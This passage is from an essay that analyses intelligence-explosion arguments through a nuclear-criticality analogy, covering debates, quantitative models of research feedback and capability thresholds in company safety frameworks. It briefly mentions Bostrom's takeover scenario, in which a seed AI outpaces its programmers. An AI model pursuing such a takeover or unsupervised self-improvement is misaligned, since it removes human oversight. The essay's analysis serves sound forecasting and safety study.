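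Sharing also makes it harder to stay ahead. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("decisive strategic advantage") considers a leading project that produces 10 per cent of its new ideas in-house and gets the rest from public discoveries. If general progress speeds up, the project's lead in ideas grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically. For example, rivals three years behind at the present pace would be less than four months behind if everyone moved ten times as fast.

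A comment on *Recursion, Magic*, another of Yudkowsky's posts from the debate, describes a different kind of leak. Unlike neutrons, which have no choice about what they do next, office workers can use better computers for things other than making better computers. This is true, and it lowers k, but k is still meaningful, as it is in a reactor that loses neutrons to other materials.

Yudkowsky replied that the feedback loop in the Engelbart example was too weak. He thought the important thing was how quickly a competitor's output becomes part of its own input, and that this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A better mouse helps an engineer a little, but an AI that improves its own design becomes a better engineer.

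Some of Hanson's case now looks weak. Hanson, who spent nine years as an AI researcher, wrote in 2014 that he had never seen the choice of architecture, or overall system design, make a huge difference. He thought software might rival human abilities "in centuries". In 2021 Yudkowsky suggested the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, as a single idea that mattered a great deal. He also argued that GPT-3, which could do many different things after one kind of training, had refuted Hanson's expectation that AI would advance separately in each field. That seems right, and it weakens the claim that a wide-ranging AI needs thousands of separately built modules.

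Hanson's objection weakens the point about leaks much less. A general method spreads from one company to another at least as easily as a specialized one. His objection is mostly about where the critical point would lie and who would control the growth. Yudkowsky allowed for this in 2013 when he asked whether one AI, "or a global population of AIs", could become critical. Even if Hanson is right about a single project, the population could still have a k above 1, which is close to the combustion case.

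### AI that helps a little

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the "gradualist torch" has passed from Hanson to Christiano. Christiano argues in *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018) that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as much impact, so the world should be changing dramatically before the most powerful systems arrive. This argument does not rely on AI being made of thousands of modules. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

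Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. He said in 2021 that AI will at some point double the productivity of the whole research effort, people and machines together. The next doubling might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. On this view, AI overtakes human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, because nothing would delay this until it is thousands of times faster. If a system could run away in a day, a system built years earlier could have run away in a month, and would already have done so.

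Christiano's takeoff is "slow" only by comparison. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the doublings together take no more than a year. He was disputing the idea that AI would go from giving almost no help with AI research to giving overwhelming help without intermediate stages.

He also rejected the idea that the decisive system would be the first to pass "neutron multiplication factor 1", calling such models "bonkers". But his own account is closer to Fermi's pile than this suggests. Human researchers correspond to the neutron source, and the pile multiplied the source's effect more and more as the multiplication factor, k, rose towards 1. When k passed 1, the neutron count kept climbing without a sudden jump, slowly enough for Fermi to control it by hand. The growth would have become violent only if the pile had gone prompt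 critical.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how long AI would spend near the critical point. Yudkowsky expected it to be very short. He wrote that people took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being just about able to build AI, which is a very short time in evolutionary terms. He concluded that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement might come only a month, or even an hour, before AI that is great at it. He also pointed out that an almost critical pile did exist before the first critical one, but only an hour before.

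Neither comparison is much evidence about AI. Ten thousand years is brief beside human evolution, but Yudkowsky gave no rule for converting that ratio into months of AI research. The hour was brief because Fermi's group had already spent weeks bringing the pile close to critical and only had to pull out a rod. The almost critical pile was still useless as a source of power, and Yudkowsky's stronger point is that a precursor can contain most of the technology and have little effect on the world. Christiano is right only if partial help with research is worth having. With software it usually is, which seems to me the main reason to prefer his account of how growth would begin.

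Christiano did think a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then suddenly began to. Fermi's group did something like this on purpose when they built the pile past its critical size with the cadmium in place. Christiano's gradual start depends on developers using each bit of help from AI as it becomes available. He was not certain they would, or that the rest of his argument held, and he put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, at about 30 per cent.

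### The bomb and the pile

Christiano named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule that worse versions of a technology come first and matter nearly as much. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace (2015) explains why this exception does not support comparing AI with a chain reaction.

In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as potent. That was an abrupt change in a technology, whereas the comparison with AI depends on an abrupt change in a single pile as it passes the critical point. Grace traces the leap to the switch from chemical to nuclear energy. The two release energy on very different scales, and nothing in nature falls between them. Chain reactions were not new, since older explosives used chemical ones.

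The two changes might be connected in one way. A bomb needs a critical mass of fissile material, which may have prevented anyone from making small, weak nuclear weapons first. Grace finds that this explains very little. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if weapons had grown steadily stronger over those years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

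The bomb does show that a technology can leap ahead, and Christiano accepted it as an example. But physicists could explain why a nuclear explosive would be so much stronger than a chemical one. Christiano said he would be "pretty persuaded" by arguments of similar strength about AI, but he had not found any. The bomb doesn't provide such an argument, because AI has no obvious counterpart to the switch to a far more concentrated source of energy.

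Grace was warning readers who only vaguely remember that someone once compared AI with nuclear weapons, but the warning applies to careful writers as well. In 2021, when Christiano asked for historical examples of sudden progress, Yudkowsky included fission weapons in his list. A few lines later he compared the rise of human intelligence to "a nuclear pile that reaches criticality", which, unlike the weapons example, illustrates a feedback loop passing a threshold.

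### What the "self" is

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. An improvement loop needs a signal that shows which changes are better, and something has to produce that signal and revise it when it stops being useful. AI companies now have good automatic signals mainly for tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and they train models to produce answers that pass the check. Salvaggio accepts that the resulting gains are real and that much of the work of building AI is coding, but doubts that models are improving at the rest of that work.

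Salvaggio cites as evidence an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. The agents could do the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses, responding to feedback and recognising when an approach had failed, and the human researchers graded their results accordingly.

Salvaggio suggests that a closed loop of this kind would be less like an explosion than like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. This is a good comparison, but it still has a critical point. The sound builds to a howl if it comes back louder after each trip round the loop and dies away if it comes back quieter, so the threshold is again a gain of 1. The difference is that the sound gets worse as it grows. A reactor operator only has to count neutrons, but anyone who estimates k for AI has to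 decide what counts as an improvement. If each gain on coding tests led to two more on coding tests and none in choosing research questions, k would be 2 for the tests and could still be well below 1 for research as a whole.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, which partly answers the question about the "self". There, the term covers everything from research in which people still do almost all the work to research in which AI does all of it, and it includes AI that builds an entirely new system instead of modifying itself. The "self" is then only a loop in which better AI helps produce better AI. A pile has no self either, and no single lump of its uranium could sustain the reaction.

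Because the definition is so broad, it is important to say what is inside the loop. A model working alone might have a k far below 1, while the same model working with a few hundred researchers, who choose the questions and throw out the bad results, might have a k above 1. Growth would then depend on how fast the researchers worked. Two people could disagree about whether AI was past the critical point because they had included different things in the loop.

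Salvaggio also dislikes the language of explosions, and calls "boom" "the key word" in the promise of an intelligence explosion. The article appeared the week Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, and mentions the valuation the company hoped for. A company about to sell shares has an obvious motive to encourage talk of explosive progress, but that motive isn't evidence about k in either direction.

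### How much the objections change

Only the objection about unequal discoveries could defeat the whole comparison. If a few unpredictable ideas account for most progress, there is no stable k to compare with 1, and the question of whether AI is critical has no useful answer. I doubt that they do, because so much of AI research consists of small improvements, but the argument from the pile cannot rule it out. Grace's objection is narrower, but it conclusively refutes the use of the bomb's sudden arrival as evidence that AI will arrive suddenly.

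Most of the other objections amend the comparison. The two-quantity objection requires k to vary as AI improves. Hanson's leaks and Salvaggio's question about the "self" mean that anyone estimating k must say whether it describes a model, a company or an economy. Christiano's argument makes a gradual approach to the critical point more likely, unless developers hold back help they could be using. These changes make k harder to estimate than it was for Fermi, who knew what was in his pile and could treat k as fixed while the pile ran.

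Salvaggio's complaint about the word "boom" concerns only the rhetoric, but it is fair, because the example behind the comparison produced half a watt of power.

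## The case that the critical point lies in the research process, not the model

Hanson and Salvaggio both asked what belongs inside the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes everything that goes into making the next AI: the current models, the researchers who use them, the computers, and the testing and training that turn an idea into a better model. The critical point is then a property of the whole process, which can pass it without the AI reaching any particular level of intelligence.

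Yudkowsky and Soares looked for thresholds in the AI's intelligence. On Burtsev's account, the same model could be subcritical at one laboratory and supercritical at another, even if it produces equally good ideas at both. The first laboratory might have a long queue for its computers and lose track of half its results, while the second tests ideas quickly and builds the best into its next model.

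### The recursive reproduction number

Burtsev measures AI's research ability by how cheaply it can complete a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. The scale is logarithmic, so capability rises by the same amount each time the cost halves. The pace of progress on this scale is a product of three factors:

pace = baseline effort × ease of further progress × boost from AI.

Baseline effort depends on staff, money and computers. The other two factors change as AI improves, and Burtsev uses three quantities to describe how:

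- The gain, a, is how much research productivity would rise with each unit of AI capability if nothing got in the way.
- Operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and the rest of the process and reaches the next model.
- Frontier hardening, σ, is how much harder further progress becomes with each unit of capability.

Suppose a is 3 and σ is 2, and the quicker laboratory has a χ of 0.8. If capability rises by 0.01, better AI makes research there 3 × 0.8 × 0.01, or 2.4 per cent, more productive. The remaining problems are 2 per cent harder, so progress speeds up by about 0.4 per cent. At the slower laboratory, where χ is 0.3, research becomes only 0.9 per cent more productive, and progress slows by about 1.1 per cent. Progress speeds up whenever χa is greater than σ, which is to say whenever

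R_AI = χa/σ

is above 1. Burtsev calls R_AI the recursive reproduction number. It is 1.2 at the quicker laboratory and 0.45 at the slower one.

A laboratory can keep many researchers and still have a high χ if they check and use the AI's results efficiently. Full automation does not guarantee a high χ, because most of the results may fail their tests.

To see why R_AI is a counterpart of k, imagine two identical laboratories and give one of them a small head start. The leader has harder problems to solve, which slows it down, but it also has better AI, which speeds it up. Call the pace of research v. Without the boost from AI, the lead would fade at a rate of vσ, so it would last for a time of about 1/(vσ). While it lasts, each unit of it produces further capability at a rate of vχa. Over its lifetime, one unit of lead therefore produces

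vχa × 1/(vσ) = χa/σ

further units. If that number is above 1 the lead widens, and if it is below 1 the other laboratory catches up.

The pace, v, cancels out of R_AI. A laboratory that doubles its staff and budget gets better AI twice as fast, but it also uses up the easy improvements twice as fast, so R_AI stays the same. Extra staff are like a stronger neutron source, which leaves k unchanged. The time an improvement takes to reach the next model doesn't change the threshold either, but it limits how fast growth can be once R_AI is above 1.

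Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that AI research is supercritical, since a large budget can make a subcritical process fast, and progress can be slow when a process has just become supercritical. Burtsev concludes that people would have to estimate the gain and the hardening over several rounds of development to tell whether the process is supercritical, and could not tell from the slope of a benchmark chart.

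This probably understates how much money matters. Spending leaves R_AI unchanged only if it has no effect on χ, a or σ, and Burtsev acknowledges that more computing power could raise χ or a. If good ideas are going untested for lack of computing power, buying more lets researchers test more of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on the final training of models. Growth can also lower χ, if the AI produces more results than people have time to review.

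### A supercritical period that nobody would notice

Burtsev's worked example puts today's capability at 0 and the limit of the present approach to AI at 1. He labels 0.5 "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is competent across a broad range of valuable tasks. He labels 0.8 "ASI", or artificial superintelligence, which is much better at the same tasks. As capability, x, rises, χ climbs from 0.5 towards 1 because the AI's work passes through the process more easily. Hardening is 2/(1 − x), so it starts at 2 and has no upper limit as x approaches 1. With a gain of 3,

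R_AI = 3 × χ × (1 − x)/2.

The last two columns of the table give the pace of progress as a multiple of today's. They follow from the same equations, without the half-year that Burtsev allows for an improvement to take effect.

| Capability, x | χ | σ | R_AI | Pace with AI's help | Pace without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (today) | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 2.2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
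| 0.2 | 0.88 | 2.5 | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 2.9 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 ("AGI") | 0.99 | 4.0 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 ("ASI") | 1.00 | 10.0 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

R_AI starts at 0.75, peaks near 1.06, and is back at about 0.75 by the level labelled AGI. It stays above 1 for about five years, during which the pace of progress rises by less than 2 per cent, too little for anyone to notice. But AI's help still matters a great deal, because it almost exactly offsets the hardening for years. By the time the AI reaches 0.5, the process is subcritical again, but progress is more than three times as fast as it would be without help.

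Burtsev ran the model with several values of the gain. The times are in years from 2026, and the peak values of R_AI follow from the formula.

| Gain, a | Peak R_AI | Years to "AGI" | Years to "ASI" | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.11 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.29 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

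With a gain of 0.5, R_AI never comes close to 1, yet the higher level still arrives about 22 years sooner than it would without feedback. The lower level arrives less than three years sooner. The higher level gains more because the last stretch before it is extremely slow without feedback, so making research there 25 to 45 per cent more productive saves far more time. Self-improving AI can therefore be important even if it is subcritical, just as Fermi's pile multiplied its neutron source many times over before it became critical.

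None of these dates is a forecast, because Burtsev had no direct measurements of the gain, the hardening or the way χ rises, and picked values that would show different kinds of behaviour. He chose the 24 years to match surveys of experts, one of which had a median date of 2050 for AGI, and describes the half-year delay as plausible. The baseline looks slow compared with other recent work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports tentative extrapolations in which, by the middle of 2028, AI can carry out research projects that last months.

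The final return to subcritical is also an assumption of the example. Because σ grows without limit near x = 1, R_AI must eventually fall below 1, however large the gain is. Burtsev says this limit belongs to one approach to AI and a breakthrough could move it. If the limit moved from 1 to 1.5 when the AI was at 0.5, hardening would fall from 4 to 2 and R_AI would jump from about 0.75 to about 1.5. AI research could then have several supercritical periods with slower stretches between them. But the model cannot be used to predict when a breakthrough will come, so Hanson's point that a few big insights may matter more than all the small ones still applies.

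### Laboratories that are supercritical only together

Hanson objected that ideas leak from one company to its rivals. Burtsev's model can include these leaks by giving each laboratory one number for what it gains from its own improvements and others for what it gains from everyone else's.

Suppose an improvement worth 1 unit at any of three laboratories leads to a further 0.6 units at the same laboratory and 0.3 at each of the other two. Each laboratory is subcritical by itself, since its own gains would run 1, 0.6, 0.36 and so on. But the three are supercritical together, because the total gain after one round is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3, or 1.2 units, and it grows by another 20 per cent every round. When the numbers are less symmetrical, the growth factor per round depends on the whole table of them and is called the table's spectral radius.

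Two lumps of uranium that are each too small to sustain a chain reaction can sustain one together if they are close enough, because neutrons that escape from one split nuclei in the other. The comparison with laboratories sharing ideas is imperfect, because a lump loses the neutrons that escape, whereas a laboratory that shares an idea still has it. Leaked ideas therefore help AI research as a whole more than escaping neutrons help the reaction in uranium, even if the leaks are bad for the laboratory that paid for the work.

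Burtsev compares an open group of laboratories, each subcritical on its own, with a world of competing blocs that share less but put in 50% more effort. The blocs reach the level labelled AGI first, after 9.0 years against 9.8, but the open group reaches ASI first, after 12.6 years against 13.4. Sharing only partly explains why the open group reaches ASI sooner, because Burtsev also assumed that improvements take twice as long to spread between the blocs. These numbers are illustrative too.

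Different parts of AI development can reinforce one another in the same way. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research organization Forethought, describes three loops, in which AI improves its software, designs better chips, and builds more chips with the help of robots. Together, the loops may be strong enough to keep accelerating even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this with a network of research fields and adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated but only 5 per cent of the work in other fields automated, growth still went to infinity within six years.

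### The returns parameter

Economists have reached a similar threshold from a different starting point. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research produces technology, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses to explain the work of Davidson and colleagues. If A is the level of technology and L is the amount of research labour, then

growth in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

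Here the constant δ measures how productive researchers are. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52 per cent. The exponent β is above 0 because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, A grows more slowly than exponentially.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, and let A be its efficiency, meaning how much research it can do with a given amount of computing power. The amount of labour is then the computing power, C, multiplied by A. Putting C × A in place of L gives

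growth in A per year = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

Technology now appears twice on the right-hand side, once because earlier discoveries affect later ones and once because better technology means more researchers. If computing power is fixed, everything depends on the exponent, which is the returns parameter:

r = 1 + λ − β.

When r is 1, A grows exponentially, and each doubling takes the same time. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, all later doublings, however many, fit into the next seven years. In the equation, A therefore becomes infinite on a definite date. Nobody expects this of a real system, and it cannot happen if each trip round the loop takes some minimum time. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last.

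Many papers use r for a different number, the ratio λ/β. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains it as the number of times efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. In the example, this ratio is 1.5, while the exponent is 1.2. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so either one shows whether growth speeds up, but their values are not interchangeable. Chan and colleagues also use r for returns to research effort, and most published estimates are of this kind.

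In this simple model, Burtsev's R_AI equals the same ratio, so both approaches have the same threshold. On a logarithmic scale, each unit of efficiency raises research output by λ and makes further progress harder by β, so χa = λ, σ = β, and R_AI = λ/β. The main difference is that the economists' equation keeps the exponents fixed, while Burtsev expects χ and σ to change as AI improves.

The threshold for k is in a different place.

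| | Below 1 | Exactly 1 | Above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k, with no neutron source | Reaction dies out | Reaction holds steady | Exponential growth |
| R_AI | Growth slower than exponential | Exponential growth | Growth faster than exponential |
| r | Growth slower than exponential | Exponential growth | Growth that outruns any exponential |

A pile with a fixed multiplication factor k has a returns parameter r of exactly 1, whatever the value of k, because doubling the number of neutrons always doubles the number in the next generation. The value of k determines whether the number of neutrons grows, while r determines whether the percentage growth rate rises. Neutrons disappear unless fissions replace them, but a laboratory keeps the improvements it has made, so research can continue to advance with r below 1, although its percentage growth rate falls. With r at 0.5, for example, A eventually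 grows in proportion to the square of time.

An r above 1 is therefore a stricter condition than a k above 1. With an r of 1, AI research would already grow like the chain reaction in a supercritical pile, and an r below 1 would not mean that progress stops.

A single fixed exponent may also be unable to describe AI research. In the standard model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this means some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates how efficiently AI works from the share of research tasks it can do, and requires the returns on both to be above 1. Improving efficiency alone leaves more and more AI researchers waiting for people to do the remaining tasks, while widening the range of tasks alone spreads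 the same computing power more thinly.

Epoch AI, a research group, has a related objection to treating λ as a constant. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion no matter how many there already are. Automation could produce millions of AI researchers, and they probably could not all find useful work at the same time. If λ falls as their number grows, r falls too, and could drop below 1 even if ideas get no harder to find than before. Under this argument, an explosion in technology is still probable, though it would be less explosive than the usual equation implies.

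### The threshold in a chain of effects

Cunningham and colleagues allow the exponents to change. They also avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Two of them explain in a note (METR, 2026) that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others require faster-than-exponential growth or an AI that needs no human help. They ask instead when there would be "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in staff or computing power.

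Their answer uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Better algorithms affect the rate of further improvement in two ways. They change how hard the next discovery is, and they make AI more capable, which helps with research. The second effect has two steps, so its strength is the product of two elasticities. Progress accelerates if

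direct effect + (algorithms' effect on capability × capability's effect on research) > 1.

Suppose a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.4 per cent and also makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable. If each 1 per cent of added capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.8 per cent, the total effect is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.8 per cent, and growth slows. If each 1 per cent of added capability instead raises it by 1.4 per cent, the total is 1.1 per cent and growth speeds up. In Jones's model, with AI doing all the research, the direct effect is 1 − β and the effect through AI is λ, so the total is again r.

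Because the steps multiply, one weak step can hold back the whole loop, and a step can weaken as AI improves. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process 10 times as efficient cuts total computing by 45 per cent. Making it 100 times as efficient cuts the total by 49.5 per cent, and no improvement to that process alone can cut it by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect gains of this kind to cause growth spurts, in which progress passes the threshold for a while and then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Burtsev's example also has a short supercritical period, but it ends because every further improvement gets harder.

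### What counts as "more than one"

An intelligence explosion is often described as a process in which each improvement leads to more than one further improvement. This description can mislead in two ways.

A k below 1 guarantees a ceiling on total improvement only if it stays below 1 by some fixed margin. In the earlier example, each gain was half the last, so k stayed at 0.5 and the total had a ceiling. Suppose instead that successive improvements are worth 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Each is smaller than the last, so k is always below 1, but it gets closer and closer to 1, rising from 0.5 at the first step to 0.99 by the 99th. The total eventually passes any limit, because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, the next four gains also add up to more than 1/2, so do the next eight, and the pattern continues each time the number of gains doubles.

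Growth without a limit can still be very slow. The total takes 83 rounds to pass 5 and 12,367 to pass 10. At one round a week, passing 10 would take about 237 years. These shrinking gains would add up quickly only if the rounds also became much shorter.

The other problem is that k depends on the choice of scale, even when the AI's progress is the same. If an AI's score doubles every round, it goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. The gains are 1, 2, 4 and 8, each twice the last, so k seems to be 2. On a scale that counts doublings, the same scores become 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Every gain is 1, so k is exactly 1. Taking logarithms a second time would make the gains shrink and k fall below 1.

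Chess ratings show that this is a practical problem. The Elo rating system is logarithmic, and each 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by about ten. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that programs which improve steadily in Elo are therefore improving exponentially in those odds. One argument for Yudkowsky's "fizzle" was that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess ratings. Measured by the odds of winning, those gains were exponential too, which is much less discouraging.

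Where Burtsev's threshold falls also depends partly on his choice of a logarithmic scale. If the cost of research tasks halves at regular intervals, the process is exactly critical in his model. If he instead measured how many times cheaper the tasks had become, the gains would grow over time and the same process would count as supercritical.

Some conclusions do not depend on the scale used to measure AI capability. In the condition that Cunningham and colleagues use, capability is only an intermediate step between algorithms and research. If a new scale doubles the measured effect of algorithms on capability, it halves the measured effect of capability on research, so the product of the two is the same for any measure of capability. Algorithmic efficiency still needs a definite unit, which Cunningham and colleagues define by the computing needed to train a model to a given standard.

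Whether a quantity would reach infinity by a fixed date is also the same on an ordinary scale and a logarithmic one, but whether it grows faster than exponentially can differ. For practical estimates of k, it is safer to ask about time. The question "Is each halving in the cost of research coming sooner than the last, with the same staff and computers?" has a definite answer, whereas "Does each improvement lead to more than one further improvement?" has none until someone specifies how large an improvement is.

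## Which ability would bring AI to the critical point

Burtsev's condition does not name any skill, but most other writers have tied the critical point to something an AI can do. Their proposals range, from least to most demanding, from being good at programming to carrying out every step of making a successor without help from people.

### Programming

A program that improves other programs can also work on its own code. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, some readers suggested that the first program good at optimizing algorithms might not be a general intelligence. It could rewrite itself as an abstract exercise, without the much harder task of understanding the world and acting in it. AI might then reach the critical point while still far below the human level at most things.

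Writing code is only part of AI research. Researchers also have to decide which experiments to run and work out what the results mean. The table shows how many times faster the whole project would go if AI sped up only the coding.

| Share of time that coding used to take | Coding 10 times as fast | Coding 100 times as fast | Instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
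| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

An AI that can only code would therefore give research one large boost, and its later improvements would add less and less, as in Cunningham and colleagues' example of a training run that AI can only partly improve. This would not hold if code became so easy to produce that the AI could replace judgement with trying thousands of ideas and keeping whatever works.

Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that Good's condition, a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity, was sufficient for an intelligence explosion but much more than necessary. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced human brains over the course of something like 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms, by an estimate he cites. Human engineers search far more intelligently but try far fewer designs. An AI could fall between the two, searching more intelligently than natural selection and trying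 more designs than engineers. It could also use each improvement in its next search, whereas *Homo erectus* never used its intelligence to plan changes to its DNA.

New programs were already entering this middle ground all the time without setting off an explosion. Yudkowsky inferred that the next one probably would not set one off either, but that the chance of some program doing so over the coming decades was much higher. He appealed to Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event that has not yet happened. If 20 such programs have set off no explosion, the rule gives a chance of about 4.5 per cent that the next one will, and about 49 per cent that at least one of the next 20 will.

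He also described a less alarming possibility. A mouse trying to modify mice would hardly do better than chance, and an AI might be just as useless at improving AI until it could do real computer science, so human researchers would have to make the improvements until then. For an upper limit, he imagined many fast copies of an AI equal to von Neumann working on computer science. If they could not build something better than themselves, neither could people. His median guess was that an explosion would take much more than an improved optimizing compiler but significantly less than the fast von Neumann copies. He said this guess rested mostly on ignorance, and the range is wide enough to include nearly every other proposal.

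### Better at AI design than its builders

In Bostrom's view, the critical ability is designing AI. The takeover scenario in *Superintelligence* opens with a "pre-criticality phase", in which researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve its own intelligence. At first the programmers do most of the work, but the AI takes on more as it gets better. The phase ends when the AI becomes better at AI design than the programmers, and an intelligence explosion follows.

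Bostrom links this moment to what he calls the "crossover", the point beyond which the system's improvement comes more from its own actions than from other people's work on it. In a pile, the equivalent point comes well before criticality. When a subcritical pile has settled, a share k of the neutrons in each generation come from earlier fissions, and the rest come from the source. Fissions supply most of the neutrons once k passes 0.5. At a k of 0.9 they supply 90 per cent, but the reaction would still die out without the source. In the same way, AI could account for nine-tenths of its own improvement and still be subcritical.

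Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as the effort and skill that go into a system, divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. Past the crossover, the AI's gains add a great deal to the skill, but growth speeds up only if recalcitrance rises more slowly, so his argument for an explosion must also assume that it does. Burtsev's comparison of gain with frontier hardening is similar.

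Bostrom gave several reasons to think recalcitrance might be low, including that an AI that had just reached human level could quickly read the internet or move to more hardware. Critics answered that developers would have used such easy gains before AI reached human level. The critics were right about reading, since developers trained language models on much of the internet long before the models could do research.

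### Human-level research

Designing a system to meet a known goal is easier than deciding which goal is worth pursuing. Three researchers discussed this difference in an interview with Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to 张's Chinese account of the interview, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Charlie O'Neill of the model-training company Baseten distinguished research with a measurable target from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the target in advance. His example was Alec Radford's decision to train a model to predict the next piece of a text when DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games. O'Neill thought no optimizer would have made this leap of intuition.

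Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said that the loop can run on its own only if an AI can set a goal, pursue it, judge the result and set a new goal, while staying on course over a long period. On this view, reaching the critical point requires all of a good researcher's abilities, including choosing what to study.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, separates coding from research in the same way. In its scenario *AI 2027*, a "superhuman coder" can do the same programming work as the best engineers, but faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. A "superhuman AI researcher", a later milestone, does the same for all AI research. In November 2026 the group's forecasters said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development. Before that update, the forecaster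 who expected it earliest had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

AI companies use similar levels in the safety frameworks that determine when they add precautions. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels for self-improvement, "High" and "Critical". A model is "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognize this either by an agent that outperforms human research scientists or by progress that, for several months, is fast enough to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

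Anthropic's 2025 policy set one level at automating all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and a higher one at making two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, in one year. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had one level for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress, and another for AI that could replace, at about the same cost, any Google team working on improving AI. Both companies issued new versions in 2026.

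Some of these levels concern what a model can do and others concern how fast progress is, but neither kind measures k. Research that reached five times its 2024 speed and then stopped accelerating would still meet OpenAI's definition of "Critical". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled, but a doubling does not by itself show that the next one will come sooner.

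The computer scientist Toby Walsh objected in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that there is no reason for the human level to be a tipping point, though he allowed that some other level might be. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe, and Darwin that people are close relatives of apes. Walsh expected AI to show that human intelligence is nothing special either. He considered the reply that people are the only animals able to design new intelligence, but answered that this assumes the conclusion, because people may not be clever enough to design an AI that can take over the job.

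A better reply does not require people to be special. The human level matters because people do the research now. An AI slightly worse than they are can only assist them, but thousands of copies of one that is slightly better and much cheaper can do their work. AI's contribution should therefore rise steeply around that level. This does not show that k passes 1 there, and "the human level" covers everyone from an entry-level researcher to Radford. Walsh's objection refutes the idea that matching people automatically starts an explosion, but there are still good reasons to watch for one.

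### A loop without people

In popular discussion in 2026, AI reaches the critical point when a model can train a stronger successor without people and the successor can do the same. That July, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves, for a smaller model. Some people wondered whether this was the critical point. However, a large model that helps train a smaller one does not meet this definition, because the smaller model may be worse at training models than the larger one.

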